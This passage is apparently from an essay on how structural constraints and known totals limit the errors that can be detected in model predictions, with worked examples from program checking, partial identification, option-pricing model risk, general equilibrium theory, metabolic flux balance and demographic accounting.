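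More simulation runs can reduce this kind of noise. Suppose total infections vary by about 10% from run to run, and a relation implies that two settings should give the same average. Detecting a 1% difference at three standard errors would take about 1,800 runs at each setting. That may be feasible for a simulation, but nobody can rerun a year of the real economy to measure output more precisely.

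Climate modellers may also struggle to tell whether a changed result comes from a mistake or from the model's natural variability, because small differences between computers can change the results of a chaotic model (*Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling*, 2025). Poor data can cause similar confusion. *A Tale from the Trenches* (2025) tested four programs that predict an organism's growth and found several faults, some of which the developers confirmed, but writing the tests and separating faulty software from faulty data took considerable manual effort. In both cases a violation may still be a useful warning, but someone has to investigate it before blaming the model.

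### Checking one answer with others

Program checking can provide stronger evidence about a single answer. A grant abstract on Grantome describes a checker as a method that runs the program on several inputs related to the original one to give a probabilistic guarantee that the original answer is right. The encyclopedia article *GI (complexity)* describes a checker by Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan for programs that decide whether two networks are identical apart from their node labels.

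Suppose the program outputs that networks G and H are different. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program to test whether the result matches G. If G and H are different, a correct program will output yes exactly when the checker picked G. If they are identical, the shuffled network contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the program can only be right by luck. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. If the program's original output is that G and H are identical, the checker uses further runs to match their nodes one at a time, and then verifies the match directly.

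Here the relations between answers leave almost no room for an undetected error, even if someone designed the program to pass the check. The measure-zero argument depends on errors being independent of the constraint, but this check does not. It works because a mathematical definition ties the answers about shuffled networks to the answer being tested. An epidemiologist cannot use this kind of check on a prediction of how many infections closing schools would prevent, because answers about other policies do not determine that number.

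### The linearity test

A test by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld shows both how much and how little relations can establish. It applies to programs that take a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, and return a single bit. Such a program is linear if

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for every pair of inputs x and y, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The test chooses x and y at random and checks this equation, which takes three queries to the program.

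Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) prove that a few such checks are likely to catch a program that is far from linear. If the program differs from every linear function on more than a fraction δ of inputs, each check detects a violation with a probability of at least 2/9 or δ/2, whichever is smaller. For example, a program with 50-bit inputs has more than a quadrillion possible inputs. If it differs from every linear function on more than 10% of them, each check has at least a 5% chance of detecting a violation. The chance that it passes 100 checks, which take only 300 queries, is therefore at most 0.6%.

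The proof defines a function g by majority vote. For a given x, each possible y gives one vote, f(y) + f(x + y), for the value of f(x), and g(x) is the majority result. Wherever f and g differ, at least half of the choices of y make the test fail, so a program that rarely fails the test must agree with g on most inputs. If the failure rate is below 2/9, more than two thirds of the votes equal g(x) for every x. The majorities for x, y and x + y are then large enough that we can choose one vote for each, all equal to their majority results, so that adding their equations gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). Therefore g is linear.

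A program that passes is therefore probably close to some linear function, but it may be the wrong one. A linear function adds up a fixed selection of the input's bits and returns whether the sum is odd or even. With n bits there are 2ⁿ such functions, and all of them pass every round. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a program that adds up the wrong selection is wrong half the time, no better than tossing a coin, and the test will never detect it.

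The numbers are almost the reverse of those for the trade table. If the program's answer to each of the 2⁵⁰ possible inputs counts as a separate prediction, linearity leaves only 50 predictions free, so it tests nearly 100% of the independent directions of error. Errors in the few remaining directions can still make the program as inaccurate as guessing. Whether this matters depends on where mistakes come from. Random corruption of the program's answers would almost never produce another linear function, but writing the formula with the wrong bits always would.

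Relations can also help correct errors. To find f(x), one can pick a random y and add the program's answers for y and x + y. If the program agrees with a linear function on 99% of inputs, the sum matches that function's value at x for at least 98% of choices of y, even if the program's own answer for x is always wrong. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld combined testing and correction in this way. The correction moves answers towards the nearest linear function, so it helps only if that function is the right one.

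A small amount of outside knowledge can identify the correct linear function. For 50-bit inputs, the right answers to the 50 inputs that contain a single 1 are enough. A comparable policy model might have 50 policies that a government can switch on or off, with effects that add up. Testers could use relations to confirm that the model adds the effects correctly, but they would still need a measured effect for each policy to check the sizes. Governments rarely have that many reliable measurements. Policies also often interact, so a correct model might break the additivity relation.

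## The case that the share depends on the decision

Both previous arguments are about all of a model's errors, but someone choosing between actions usually needs only a few combinations of its predictions. On the third view, users therefore learn very little from a general figure for the share of detectable error, whether it is 3.5% or nearly 100%. They need to know how tightly the constraints restrict the quantity their decision depends on.

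### From an error to a bad decision

Suppose an action's payoff is a weighted sum of the n quantities the model predicts, with c as the vector of weights. A ministry that cares only about consumption in the four-number economy has c = (1, 0, 0, 0). If the prediction has error e, the predicted payoff is wrong by c·e, which is each quantity's error times its weight, summed over all n quantities.

Let N = I − P, where P is the matrix that extracts the detectable part of an error. N then extracts the undetectable part. If an error is wholly undetectable, Ne = e, and because N is symmetric,

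c·e = c·(Ne) = (Nc)·e.

The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. An undetectable error of size r can therefore change the payoff by at most

r‖Nc‖,

which is r times the length of c's projection on the null space. An error that points in the same direction as Nc reaches this maximum. Without constraints, the maximum would be r‖c‖, so the constraints leave a share ‖Nc‖/‖c‖ of the worst-case payoff error.

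In the four-number economy, the constraint vector is (1, 1, 1, −1). The part of (1, 0, 0, 0) along it is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25). Subtracting that part leaves Nc = (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25), which has length √0.75, or about 0.87. The constraint therefore leaves 87% of the worst-case error in a decision that depends only on consumption. If r is 10, the worst undetectable error is about (8.7, −2.9, −2.9, 2.9), which satisfies the identity and overstates consumption by 8.7.

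The same identity does much more for some decisions than for others:

| The decision depends on | Worst error without the identity, r = 10 | Worst undetectable error, r = 10 | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 10.0 | 8.7 | 87% |
| Total spending | 17.3 | 8.7 | 50% |
| Consumption minus investment | 14.1 | 14.1 | 100% |
| The residual | 20.0 | 0 | 0% |

Constraints can remove all the error that matters for a real decision, not just for an artificial one based on the residual, whose true value is always zero. In the 57-sector trade table with known totals, they remove all the worst-case error for a decision that depends on the steel industry's total sales. With the same model and constraints, a decision that depends on steel sales to carmakers keeps 56/57 of its worst-case error, or about 98%.

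The intermediate percentages depend on how one weighs errors in different quantities, but a result of zero holds in any units, because undetectable errors cannot affect a payoff that is a combination of the constrained totals. For payoffs that are not weighted sums, such as the government's share of income, the formula still works approximately for small errors, with c as the payoff's rate of change with respect to each quantity.

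The formula also describes a worst case, which can be much larger than the typical error. If undetectable errors of size r are equally likely in every direction of the null space, the typical payoff error is the worst case divided by √(n − k). For one cell of the trade table, the worst case is then 56 times the typical error, and an undetectable error would have to be concentrated on that cell to reach it.

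A bigger gap in the formula is r. Linear equations don't limit the size of an undetectable error, so the limit has to come from somewhere else.

### Reporting every answer that fits

One solution is to skip the assumption about r and work out which answers are compatible with what people know. Econometricians call this partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, defines a quantity as partially identified if the data and assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but still leave more than one. The analyst reports all the remaining values, and a decision maker can then see whether the same action is best for every one of them.

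Unlike sampling error, the width of the set doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If a survey never reaches a tenth of the population, doubling its size won't reveal how that tenth would have answered.

Medical treatment provides a simple case. Suppose 70% of patients with some condition received monitoring and 80% of them survived, while the other 30% received aggressive treatment and 90% of them survived. A health service wants to give everyone the same treatment. Survival under universal monitoring would be

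0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × u,

where u is the share of the aggressively treated patients who would have survived with monitoring. Nobody observed u, but as a proportion it must lie between 0 and 1. Universal monitoring would therefore give a survival rate between 56% and 86%. The same reasoning puts universal aggressive treatment between 27% and 97%. In general, the width of each range equals the share of patients who did not receive that treatment.

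These ranges are enough for some decisions. If the health service only needs to know whether universal monitoring would keep at least half of the patients alive, the ranges show that it would. They don't show which treatment is better, because the advantage of aggressive treatment could be anything from −59 to +41 percentage points. For two treatments and an outcome between 0 and 1, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. In an *Acceptance speech* (2026) for a Frontiers award, Manski said that data and credible assumptions commonly fail to show whether one policy outperforms another.

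Further assumptions can narrow the range. In Manski's example, three clinicians' records separately put a treatment's survival probability at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If their patients have the same true survival probability, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The first range is the narrowest but adds nothing, because the other two already exclude everything it excludes. Similarly, the value of an extra constraint equation depends on its direction and on the equations already there.

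If the clinicians' patients differ, however, the narrower range could be wrong. Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, a general trade-off that Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Structural constraints are safe assumptions because they hold for every correct prediction. An analyst can start with the range these constraints allow, then show how much of any further narrowing depends on disputable assumptions.

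When the best action still varies within the range, Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest. In the treatment example, survival could be up to 41 percentage points lower under monitoring than under the better option, and up to 59 points lower under aggressive treatment, so the rule selects monitoring. The rule gives a way to choose under this uncertainty, but it doesn't show that monitoring is better.

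### Known totals and unknown overlaps

A particularly useful set of ranges applies when people know how common two things are but not how often they occur together. If the probabilities of A and B are a and b, the probability of both lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

The overlap between two groups cannot be larger than the smaller group. If the sizes of the two groups add up to more than the population, they must overlap by at least the excess. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who formalised an idea George Boole had suggested a century earlier.

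For example, suppose that in a city of a million households, 40% have lost their main source of income and 30% have no savings. The share with both problems could be anything from zero to 30%. A model that predicts 5% and one that predicts 25% would both match the known figures, and neither would contain a negative number. If the city can afford to support 350,000 households, it can promise help to every household with both problems, whichever model is right. If it can afford to support only 200,000, it can keep that promise if the first model is right, but not if the second is.

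The four combinations of income and savings form a two-by-two table. Its totals give three independent equations for four cells, so one direction of error is always free. Positivity then determines how far a prediction can move in that direction. If 4% had lost their income and 3% had no savings, the overlap would lie between zero and 3%. If the figures were 90% and 80%, it would lie between 70% and 80%. The dimension count is the same in all three cases, but the ranges are 30, 3 and 10 percentage points wide. Positivity contributes more here than it did to the dimension count, because the totals leave only one direction for it to restrict.

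Manski (2018) studied a related problem in patient care. A doctor may know the risk of an illness among patients of a certain kind, and how many of them have some further attribute, but not the risk for those who have it. If the overall risk is 10% and half the patients have the attribute, the risk for that half is between zero and 20%. The doctor can therefore rule out a treatment for these patients if it is worth giving only above a 25% risk, but needs more information if it is worth giving above 15%.

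### Models that match the same prices

Financial markets offer a larger test of how much remains undetermined after a model matches a set of figures. A call option is the right to buy something, such as a basket of shares, at a fixed price on a fixed date. The payoff of an ordinary option depends only on the share price on that date, while the payoff of a barrier option also depends on earlier prices. One common type of barrier option becomes worthless if the share price ever falls below a certain level.

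Ordinary options trade widely, so banks can observe their prices. To value rarer contracts, they often choose a model's parameters to match those prices and then use the model for the rest. As Haugh (2016), in *Model Risk*, explains, ordinary option prices contain information about the distribution of the share price on each date separately, but not about how its levels on different dates are related. The gap is the same as in the household example, with dates instead of household problems. (Market prices are data, not structural constraints, but matching them also fixes some combinations of a model's predictions and leaves others free.)

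In *A Perfect Calibration! Now What?* (2004), Schoutens, Simons and Tistaert fitted a range of models to the prices of options on the Eurostoxx 50, an index of large European companies, on 7 October 2003. The fitted models then gave different prices for other contracts. In *Calibration Risk for Exotic Options in the Heston model*, Detlefsen and Härdle summarise the differences as 15% for lookback options (which depend on the highest or lowest level the index reaches), 40% for cliquets (chains of options whose terms reset along the way) and 200% for barrier options.

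The disagreement also varied within a single type of contract. Haugh reproduces prices from seven of the models for an option that becomes worthless if the index falls to a set barrier. When the barrier is well below the index's current level, the seven prices almost coincide. The index is then unlikely to reach the barrier, so the contract is nearly an ordinary option, and all the models already match ordinary option prices.

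How much disagreement one finds depends on which models one compares. Westermark's *Barrier Option Pricing* used the same 144 Eurostoxx option prices and found that four models gave very similar prices for barrier options. But the four are variants of one basic model, with jumps or a second source of volatility added, so their agreement is weak evidence that a different kind of model would agree too. Airoldi (2025), in *A High-Level Framework for Practically Model-Independent Pricing*, found that models fitted to the same ordinary options tend in practice to value other contracts similarly, and developed a method that produces narrow price ranges. But Airoldi also accepts that models that match the observed prices exactly can value other contracts markedly differently if they make different assumptions about future volatility.

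Agreement between models is also different from accuracy. *Vanna-Volga methods applied to FX derivatives* (2009) compared two standard models with prices for several less common currency options and found neither satisfactory. One model's assumptions suited the dollar–franc market better and the other's suited dollar–yen, but ordinary option prices had not revealed this difference. Room for error doesn't always lead to large errors, however. In *A Wiener Chaos Approach to Martingale Modelling and Implied Volatility Calibration* (2026), a model with far more parameters than it needed was fitted to ordinary option prices generated by a known model. It then reproduced the known model's prices for three other types of contract reasonably well.

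The clearest example of dependence on the decision is a small interest-rate model in Haugh's notes. It has 20 parameters and must match 10 market interest rates. Haugh set the 10 parameters that control volatility to 0.005, chose the other 10 to match the rates, and used the model to price an option on an interest-rate contract worth $1 million. The price was $1,339. With the volatility parameters at 0.01 and the others refitted, the model matched the same 10 rates, but the price was $1,962, or 47% higher. Both versions give the same price for a simple bond, because its value depends only on the interest rates, so the choice of volatility parameters matters for pricing the option but not the bond.

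Conversely, a doubtful model can give good answers. Bermudan swaptions allow the holder to enter an interest-rate contract on any of several dates. In 2001, Longstaff, Santa-Clara and Schwartz criticised banks for pricing them with models that had only one source of randomness. Andersen and Andreasen replied that the prices were quite accurate, because banks had fitted the models to similar options with a single exercise date. Haugh describes the Bermudan contracts as within or close to the "span" of the contracts used for fitting. In the formula, c is almost a combination of the constraints, so ‖Nc‖ is small even if the model is badly wrong elsewhere.

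Cont proposed measuring model risk using models that are compatible with market prices. Detlefsen and Härdle describe the simplest version as the highest price from these models minus the lowest. This is close to partial identification, except that the range covers only the models someone thought to include. Fitting those models more closely doesn't necessarily narrow the range. Detlefsen and Härdle found that even one model's prices differed depending on how they measured its fit, by up to 13% for barrier options, and that models with better fits did not have less of this risk.

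### When the decision is unknown

These calculations require knowing c, and often nobody does. A ministry may commission a model to forecast tax revenue and later use it to design unemployment benefits. If the decision could depend on any combination of the predictions, the worst-case share is 100% whenever the null space contains any error. If c is equally likely to point in any direction, the average value of ‖Nc‖²/‖c‖² is (n − k)/n, which is the untested share from the dimension count and is again 96.5% for the trade table. Without information about the decision, the third view therefore adds little to the first.

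But complete ignorance is unusual. The developers of an epidemic model may know that governments will use it to decide on school closures and hospital capacity. They can calculate a range for each use and warn against other uses. They may still be unsure about the weights, because people disagree about how many lost school days are acceptable to prevent one death. They can then check whether the best action changes within a range of weights as well as a range of predictions.

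A harder objection applies to AI systems that choose among many actions. Comparing two policies requires two sets of predictions, whose errors may differ. If the model overstates consumption by 8.7 under both policies, it still ranks them correctly. But if it overstates consumption by 8.7 under one and understates it by 8.7 under the other, a policy that appears ahead by 17 may be worse. With thousands of candidates, there are more chances for an error to put the wrong one first.

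Competition between banks can have a similar effect. Haugh quotes Jim Gatheral, who wrote about volatility models for practitioners, on traders bidding to sell a complicated contract. The lowest price won, so the business went to traders whose models undervalued the contract and made a bad deal look good. The models' errors might still have been modest on average across all the contracts they priced.

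Someone who accepts the third view can calculate the range of possible payoffs for every candidate action and reject any action whose best payoff is below another's worst. This is practical for a short list of policies, and a safety gate could require it. It is harder if the system can invent its own plans, since each new plan may depend on a combination of predictions that nobody has examined. The range would then have to be calculated after the system proposes a plan and before it acts, and would need to cover situations for which there may be no data.

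## How many constraints economies, societies and organisms supply

The dimension counts so far have used almost only bookkeeping equations. If economies, societies and organisms obey many other exact laws, those counts overstate how much error goes untested. Economists usually assume that people choose rationally, which implies many such equations for a single person's choices, but most of them no longer hold when many people's choices are added together.

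### Market demand and Walras's law

Take an economy in which people own goods and trade them, and nobody produces anything. The market excess demand for a good is the amount people want to have at given prices, minus the amount they already own. If everyone spends exactly what their own goods are worth, the excess demands have a total value of zero:

p·Z(p) = 0,

where p is the list of prices and Z(p) is the list of excess demands. Economists call this Walras's law. If bread costs 2 and fish costs 3, and people want 6 more loaves than exist, they must also want 4 fewer fish than exist. Prices are in equilibrium when every excess demand is zero.

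Homogeneity and continuity are nearly as basic. Homogeneity means that doubling every price leaves demand unchanged, because the goods people own also double in value. Continuity means that tiny price changes don't make demand jump. But at any one set of prices, Walras's law is the only equation relating the excess demands to each other. With 50 goods, it tests one of 50 directions of error, or 2%.

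A single rational consumer is much more constrained. Suppose the consumer receives just enough money to make up for any small price rise. A rise in the price of tea must then change their demand for coffee by the same amount as an equal rise in the price of coffee would change their demand for tea. This rule applies to every pair of goods. Fifty goods form 1,225 pairs, so a model of one person's shopping could fail this test in hundreds of ways.

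### The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem

Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, found that very little of this carries over to a market. At any one set of prices, the excess demands and their rates of change can take any values consistent with Walras's law. In 1974, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu extended the result to the whole function relating prices to excess demands.

Chiappori and Ekeland, in *Individual Excess Demands*, prove a version for twice-differentiable functions. If such a function satisfies homogeneity and Walras's law, and there are at least as many consumers as goods, one can invent rational consumers whose excess demands add up to it over a given bounded range of prices that stays away from zero. A standard textbook sums this up as "anything goes", as Tohmé (2006) recounts in *Rolf Mantel and the Computability of General Equilibria*.

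The proof relies on the freedom to rescale one consumer's trades. At each set of prices, the consumer trades in some direction, for instance selling goods 2 and 3 to buy good 1. Chiappori and Ekeland show that multiplying the size of these trades by any smooth positive function of relative prices gives trades that some other rational consumer would make.

Suppose there are three goods, each with a price of 1. Walras's law then requires the three excess demands to sum to zero. Choose three consumers who trade in the directions (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). To get a market excess demand of (3, 0, −3), multiply the first consumer's trade by 3, the second's by 2 and the third's by 1:

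(6, −3, −3) + (−2, 4, −2) + (−1, −1, 2) = (3, 0, −3).

Adding positive multiples of these directions can produce any three numbers that sum to zero. Doing this at every set of prices, with multiples that change smoothly as prices change, produces the entire function. The number of consumers matters because, with only the first two, the third good would always be in excess supply.

The result for market demand, the total amount people buy with given incomes, is harder to prove. Each consumer's purchases must cost exactly what the consumer has to spend, so their size is no longer free. The problem becomes a system of nonlinear partial differential equations. In 1999, Chiappori and Ekeland solved it for analytic functions, which equal their own power series near each point. Their solution holds only near a given set of prices. When they wrote *Individual Excess Demands*, it was still unknown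 whether the solution extended to all prices, or to functions that are smooth but not analytic.

A model could predict a very strange pattern of market demand, and someone who saw only prices and total excess demand could not rule out that rational consumers could produce it. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1991 that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications" (quoted in Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 2002, *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*).

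Even if everyone has the same preferences and owns the same mix of goods, in different amounts, the market can still have any excess demand function that meets the basic conditions. Brown (1997) describes this theorem, by Kirman and Koch, in *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*.

The theorem establishes only what is possible, which may not be typical. Crockett, Friedman and Oprea (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Preferences and General Equilibrium*, measured real preferences in a laboratory. In each session, 28 participants divided a budget between two securities, one of which paid if a coin landed heads and the other if it landed tails. They did this twice at each of 25 prices. The researchers then added up the choices to calculate the excess demand of economies made up of these participants.

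About half of the simplest economies, built from copies of just two participants, had either no equilibrium or several, as the theorem allows. But all 16 of the more varied, 12-person economies had exactly one, apparently because differences between people cancelled out the odd behaviour. A forecaster might reasonably distrust a model that predicted several equilibria for a large and diverse market, but that would be a judgement about what is likely rather than a structural constraint, because a correct prediction could violate it. These economies also had only two goods, which makes them very different from a national economy.

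### Restrictions that appear when incomes are known

Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, showed that Arrow's conclusion depends on what economists observe. Excess demand is hard to observe because it is always zero in equilibrium. They showed that rational behaviour does restrict the data if economists instead observe market prices, the total amount of each good and each person's income on several occasions, even if they never observe what anyone consumes.

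*Testable implications of general equilibrium models* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2009) gives an example with two goods and two observations. In a version with rounder numbers, an economy has 10 loaves and 1 fish in the first week, when a loaf costs 10 and a fish costs 1. In the second week it has 1 loaf and 10 fish, and the prices are reversed. The goods are worth 101 in total each week. The two consumers, Ana and Ben, each have an income of 50.5 in both weeks.

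At first-week prices, all the goods available in the second week would cost only 20, so in the first week Ana could have afforded whatever she consumed in the second, with money left over. If she is rational and her tastes don't change, she must prefer her first-week choice to her second-week one. But all the goods available in the first week would also cost only 20 at second-week prices, so by the same reasoning she must prefer her second-week choice, which is a contradiction. No division of the bread and fish between Ana and Ben makes these figures consistent with rational choice, so a model that predicted them for two rational consumers would be wrong.

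Now suppose nobody knows the incomes. The same prices and quantities are then consistent with rational behaviour. Ana might like only bread and Ben only fish. Ana could have had an income of 100 in the first week and bought all 10 loaves, then had an income of 1 in the second week and bought the only loaf. Ben could have done the reverse with fish. Partial information about incomes could still restore the contradiction, for example if a minimum-income law guaranteed Ana more than 20 in both weeks.

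Brown and Matzkin's general test asks whether there are unobserved consumption bundles that meet three requirements. Each person's bundle must cost exactly their income, the bundles must add up to the total supply, and each person's choices must be consistent with stable preferences. As Cherchye and colleagues write it, the last requirement is that for each person and every pair of occasions s and t,

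φₜ ≤ φₛ + λₛ(pₛ·qₜ − Iₛ).

Here φ is the person's level of satisfaction, λ is the extra satisfaction they would get from a little more money, q is what they consume and I is their income. Only prices and incomes are observable. A theorem by Tarski and Seidenberg guarantees that the unknowns can be eliminated, leaving conditions on prices and incomes alone. Similarly, if a is not zero, ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution for x exactly when b² is at least 4ac.

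In practice the elimination can take far too long. Cherchye and colleagues proved that the test is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They recommend integer programming, a standard approach to such problems, and shortcuts that sometimes give a quick answer.

Chiappori and colleagues studied how equilibrium prices vary with the goods each person owns. In one of their examples, with two goods, the relative price is a ratio of two weighted sums of everyone's holdings. For 100 people, this formula has 399 free coefficients. Assuming that the prices come from rational consumers leaves only 102 free, which removes about three quarters of the directions in which the formula could be wrong. They also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the relation between prices and holdings reveals each person's preferences. But if economists see only the total amount of each good,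 and there are at least as many people as goods, the theory imposes no local restrictions.

Cherchye and colleagues show that prices and total quantities can contradict rational behaviour only if there are fewer consumers than goods and fewer consumers than observations. A household, or a few countries trading with each other, can meet both conditions, but a national economy has far more people than the categories of goods that statisticians track. When either condition fails, testing for rational behaviour requires data on individuals.

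Some economies lack testable restrictions even when everyone's budget is known. Brown and Matzkin's result assumes that nobody cares what anyone else consumes. Carvajal (2002), in *Testable Restrictions of General Equilibrium Theory in Exchange Economies with Externalities*, dropped that assumption and found that the theory then restricts the data only with observations of individual choices or a further assumption about preferences. Models of social behaviour face this problem constantly, because people respond to their neighbours, colleagues and friends. In a companion paper, *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains* (2002), Carvajal found that assuming each person chooses the best response to everyone else's choices does restrict the data, but called the restrictions "extremely weak".

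Assuming that markets have stable equilibria adds nothing new to test either. Brown describes work with Chris Shannon on economies in which each person's share of total income is fixed. In these economies, any finite set of observations that is consistent with rational consumers is also consistent with equilibria that are stable and have no others nearby.

A more basic problem with using any of these restrictions to check a world model is that real people sometimes choose inconsistently, and their tastes change. If Ana lost her taste for bread between the two weeks, a model that predicted the "impossible" figures could be right. Walras's law has a better claim to be a structural constraint, because it follows from people's budgets and doesn't require them to choose well.

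### Measuring how demanding a restriction is

A restriction may be testable in principle but almost impossible to violate. *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) points out that when household data satisfy the conditions for rational choice, it is hard to tell whether the theory has succeeded or the conditions are so loose that nearly any behaviour would satisfy them.

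They use a measure of predictive success proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten in 1991:

m = r − a,

where r is the share of observed cases that satisfy the theory and a is the share of all possible outcomes that would satisfy it. A theory that everything satisfies has r = 1 and a = 1, so it scores zero. A theory scores close to 1 if it allows very few outcomes and the data nearly always fall among them.

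For example, suppose a household has 12 to spend on two goods, which cost 1 and 2 on one occasion and 2 and 1 on another. Its choices are inconsistent if it could have afforded each chosen bundle on the occasion when it chose the other. On each occasion, a third of the possible ways to spend the whole budget would also have been affordable on the other. A household that spent its whole budget at random would therefore be inconsistent with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so a is 8/9, or about 0.89. Even if 95% of real households passed the test, m would be only 0.06.

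Different prices would not make the test much harder. With two goods and two budgets, random choices pass at least three quarters of the time whatever the prices and incomes, so m cannot exceed 0.25. If the household's income rises enough that it can afford everything it could before and more, it cannot fail the test. More goods and more occasions can make the test harder, but only if some budgets overlap without one containing the other.

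In the 2010 working-paper version of their study, Beatty and Crawford applied Selten's measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They concluded that accounting for how demanding the test is can radically change how well economic theory appears to perform. The pass rate alone is therefore weak evidence that the theory describes these households well.

A high score means that the test would be hard to pass by chance, not that the prediction is accurate. By the measure-zero argument, a = 0 for any exact equation that isn't built in. A trade table with correct totals would therefore get the highest possible score, even though the totals leave most directions of error untested.

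### Mass balance in a bacterium

Cells supply many more equations than markets do. Biologists who model metabolism list a cell's chemical reactions and how much of each substance, or metabolite, each reaction uses up or produces. They put these amounts into a matrix S, with one row per metabolite and one column per reaction. If v is the list of reaction rates, or fluxes, then Sv gives how fast the amount of each metabolite changes.

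Flux balance analysis assumes that the cell is in a steady state, with each metabolite produced as fast as it is used:

Sv = 0.

Flux balance analysis also puts upper and lower bounds on the fluxes. For instance, some reactions can run in only one direction, and the cell can take up only so much sugar. The steady state is an approximation, but usually a good one because most metabolites turn over much faster than the cell grows. The exact balance constraint would include the small changes in the amount of each metabolite.

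In a simple cell, sugar enters at rate v₁. Two alternative pathways, with rates v₂ and v₃, turn the sugar into a building block, which the cell uses to grow at rate v₄. The balance for sugar is v₁ = v₂ + v₃, and the balance for the building block is v₂ + v₃ = v₄. There are four rates and two independent equations, which leaves two free directions. Even if biologists measure a sugar uptake of 10, v₂ could be anything from 0 to 10. The balances therefore can't determine whether a drug that blocked the first pathway would do nothing or stop growth until the cell switched to the other.

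A widely used teaching model of the bacterium *E. coli* covers its central metabolism with 95 reactions and 72 metabolites. Its matrix has a rank of 67 rather than 72, because five of the balances follow from others. For example, the reactions convert ATP, ADP and AMP (molecules that carry energy) into each other but never create or destroy the group as a whole. If two of the three are in balance, the third must be too. The number of free directions is therefore

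95 − 67 = 28,

and the balances test about 71% of the directions of error, compared with 3.5% in the trade table. A much larger model of the same bacterium, iML1515, has 2,712 reactions and 1,877 metabolites. The rank cannot exceed the number of metabolites, so at least 835 directions are free, but the balances may still test up to 69%.

These percentages make the constraints look more informative than they are. If a pathway turns one substance into another through ten steps in a row, the nine substances in between give nine balance equations, which require only that the ten steps run at the same rate. Describing the pathway as a single reaction would remove nine fluxes and nine equations, lowering the tested share without losing any information about how much the pathway produces. The 28 free directions are a better guide than the 71%, because they describe what the constraints leave undetermined,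 such as which pathways the cell uses and which waste products it releases.

Flux variability analysis finds the lowest and highest flux through each reaction that the constraints allow. Modellers often also assume that the cell grows as fast as it can. In the teaching model, with oxygen available and sugar uptake capped at 10 units, this assumption fixes the flux through aconitase, an enzyme in the cell's main energy-producing cycle, at about 6.0. If the cell only has to reach 90% of its maximum growth, the same flux can be anywhere from about 0.8 to 8.9. Much of the model's apparent precision therefore comes from the growth assumption, which is a hypothesis about evolution and could be false for a particular strain.

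Some ranges are wide even at maximum growth. The model contains two reactions that undo each other, one turning succinate into fumarate and the other turning fumarate back into succinate. They can run in a circle with no effect on any balance. The analysis therefore allows the second reaction a flux of anything from zero to almost 1,000, a limit that modellers chose simply as a very large number. Real cells can't run such a loop for nothing, because a chemical reaction needs a source of energy to drive it. Thermodynamics thus supplies true constraints beyond mass balance, and adding them closes the loop. (Without them, some metabolic models can even produce usable energy from nothing.)

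Flux balance models normally have these mass balances built in, so the balances could reveal errors only in a learned model that predicted each flux separately or in separate laboratory measurements.

### Births, deaths and moves

Human populations have balances of the same kind, but each one involves quantities that no other equation determines. Suppose a country's population at each age is known, and a model predicts the total number of births over the next year. For each of 101 groups (those who will be under one at the end of the year, those who will be one, and so on up to 100 or more), it also predicts the final population, the deaths and the net migration. That makes 304 numbers but only 101 equations, one for each group's balance, so about two thirds of the directions of error are free.

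The modeller can choose any number of births and any deaths and migration for each group, and the equations then determine the final populations. Positivity also requires that a group not lose more people than it has. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new child benefit would raise the number of births, and one model predicts 200,000 births with the benefit while another predicts 230,000. Both can produce populations that balance in every later year. Fertility, mortality and migration rates, and their responses to policy, come from past data and assumptions about the future.

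Movement within a country is even less constrained. Italy's 20 regions have 20 × 19 = 380 possible migration flows between them. If statisticians know each region's net gain or loss from internal migration, they have 20 equations, but one follows from the others because every person who leaves one region arrives in another. The 19 independent equations leave 361 of the 380 degrees of freedom, or 95%, unconstrained. For example, a model could add 1,000 people moving from Lombardy to Sicily and 1,000 moving from Sicily to Lombardy without changing any region's net gain or loss.

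Contacts between people are better constrained. Epidemic models often use a table of how many people of each age group a person meets in a day. If 10 million children each meet an average of two adults a day, there are 20 million such meetings, so 40 million adults must each meet an average of half a child. With 16 age groups of known size, there are 256 averages and 120 equations, one for each pair of different groups. The equations test about 47% of the directions in which the averages could be wrong. But a model that doubled every average would still satisfy them, and they don't constrain how likely a meeting is to spread the disease.

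### Missing constraints and missing observations

The counts for these examples differ widely:

| What the model predicts | Quantities | Independent equations | Tested share of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess demand for 50 goods at one set of prices | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Sales between 57 sectors with known totals | 3,249 | 113 | 3.5% |
| Moves between 20 regions with known net migration | 380 | 19 | 5% |
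| Births, deaths, migration and population by age | 304 | 101 | 33% |
| Daily contacts between 16 age groups | 256 | 120 | 47% |
| Fluxes in the small *E. coli* model | 95 | 67 | 71% |

Metabolism has many more constraints than bookkeeping supplies, because chemistry provides a balance for every substance and thermodynamics adds further limits. Market demand looks almost unconstrained when economists see only totals, but restrictions appear once they know individual incomes. Better data would therefore allow more tests, provided that consumers are rational enough for the restrictions to hold. A second count of migration also adds a test, without the need to assume rationality. If the region people leave and the region they enter both count the same moves, the two counts should agree.

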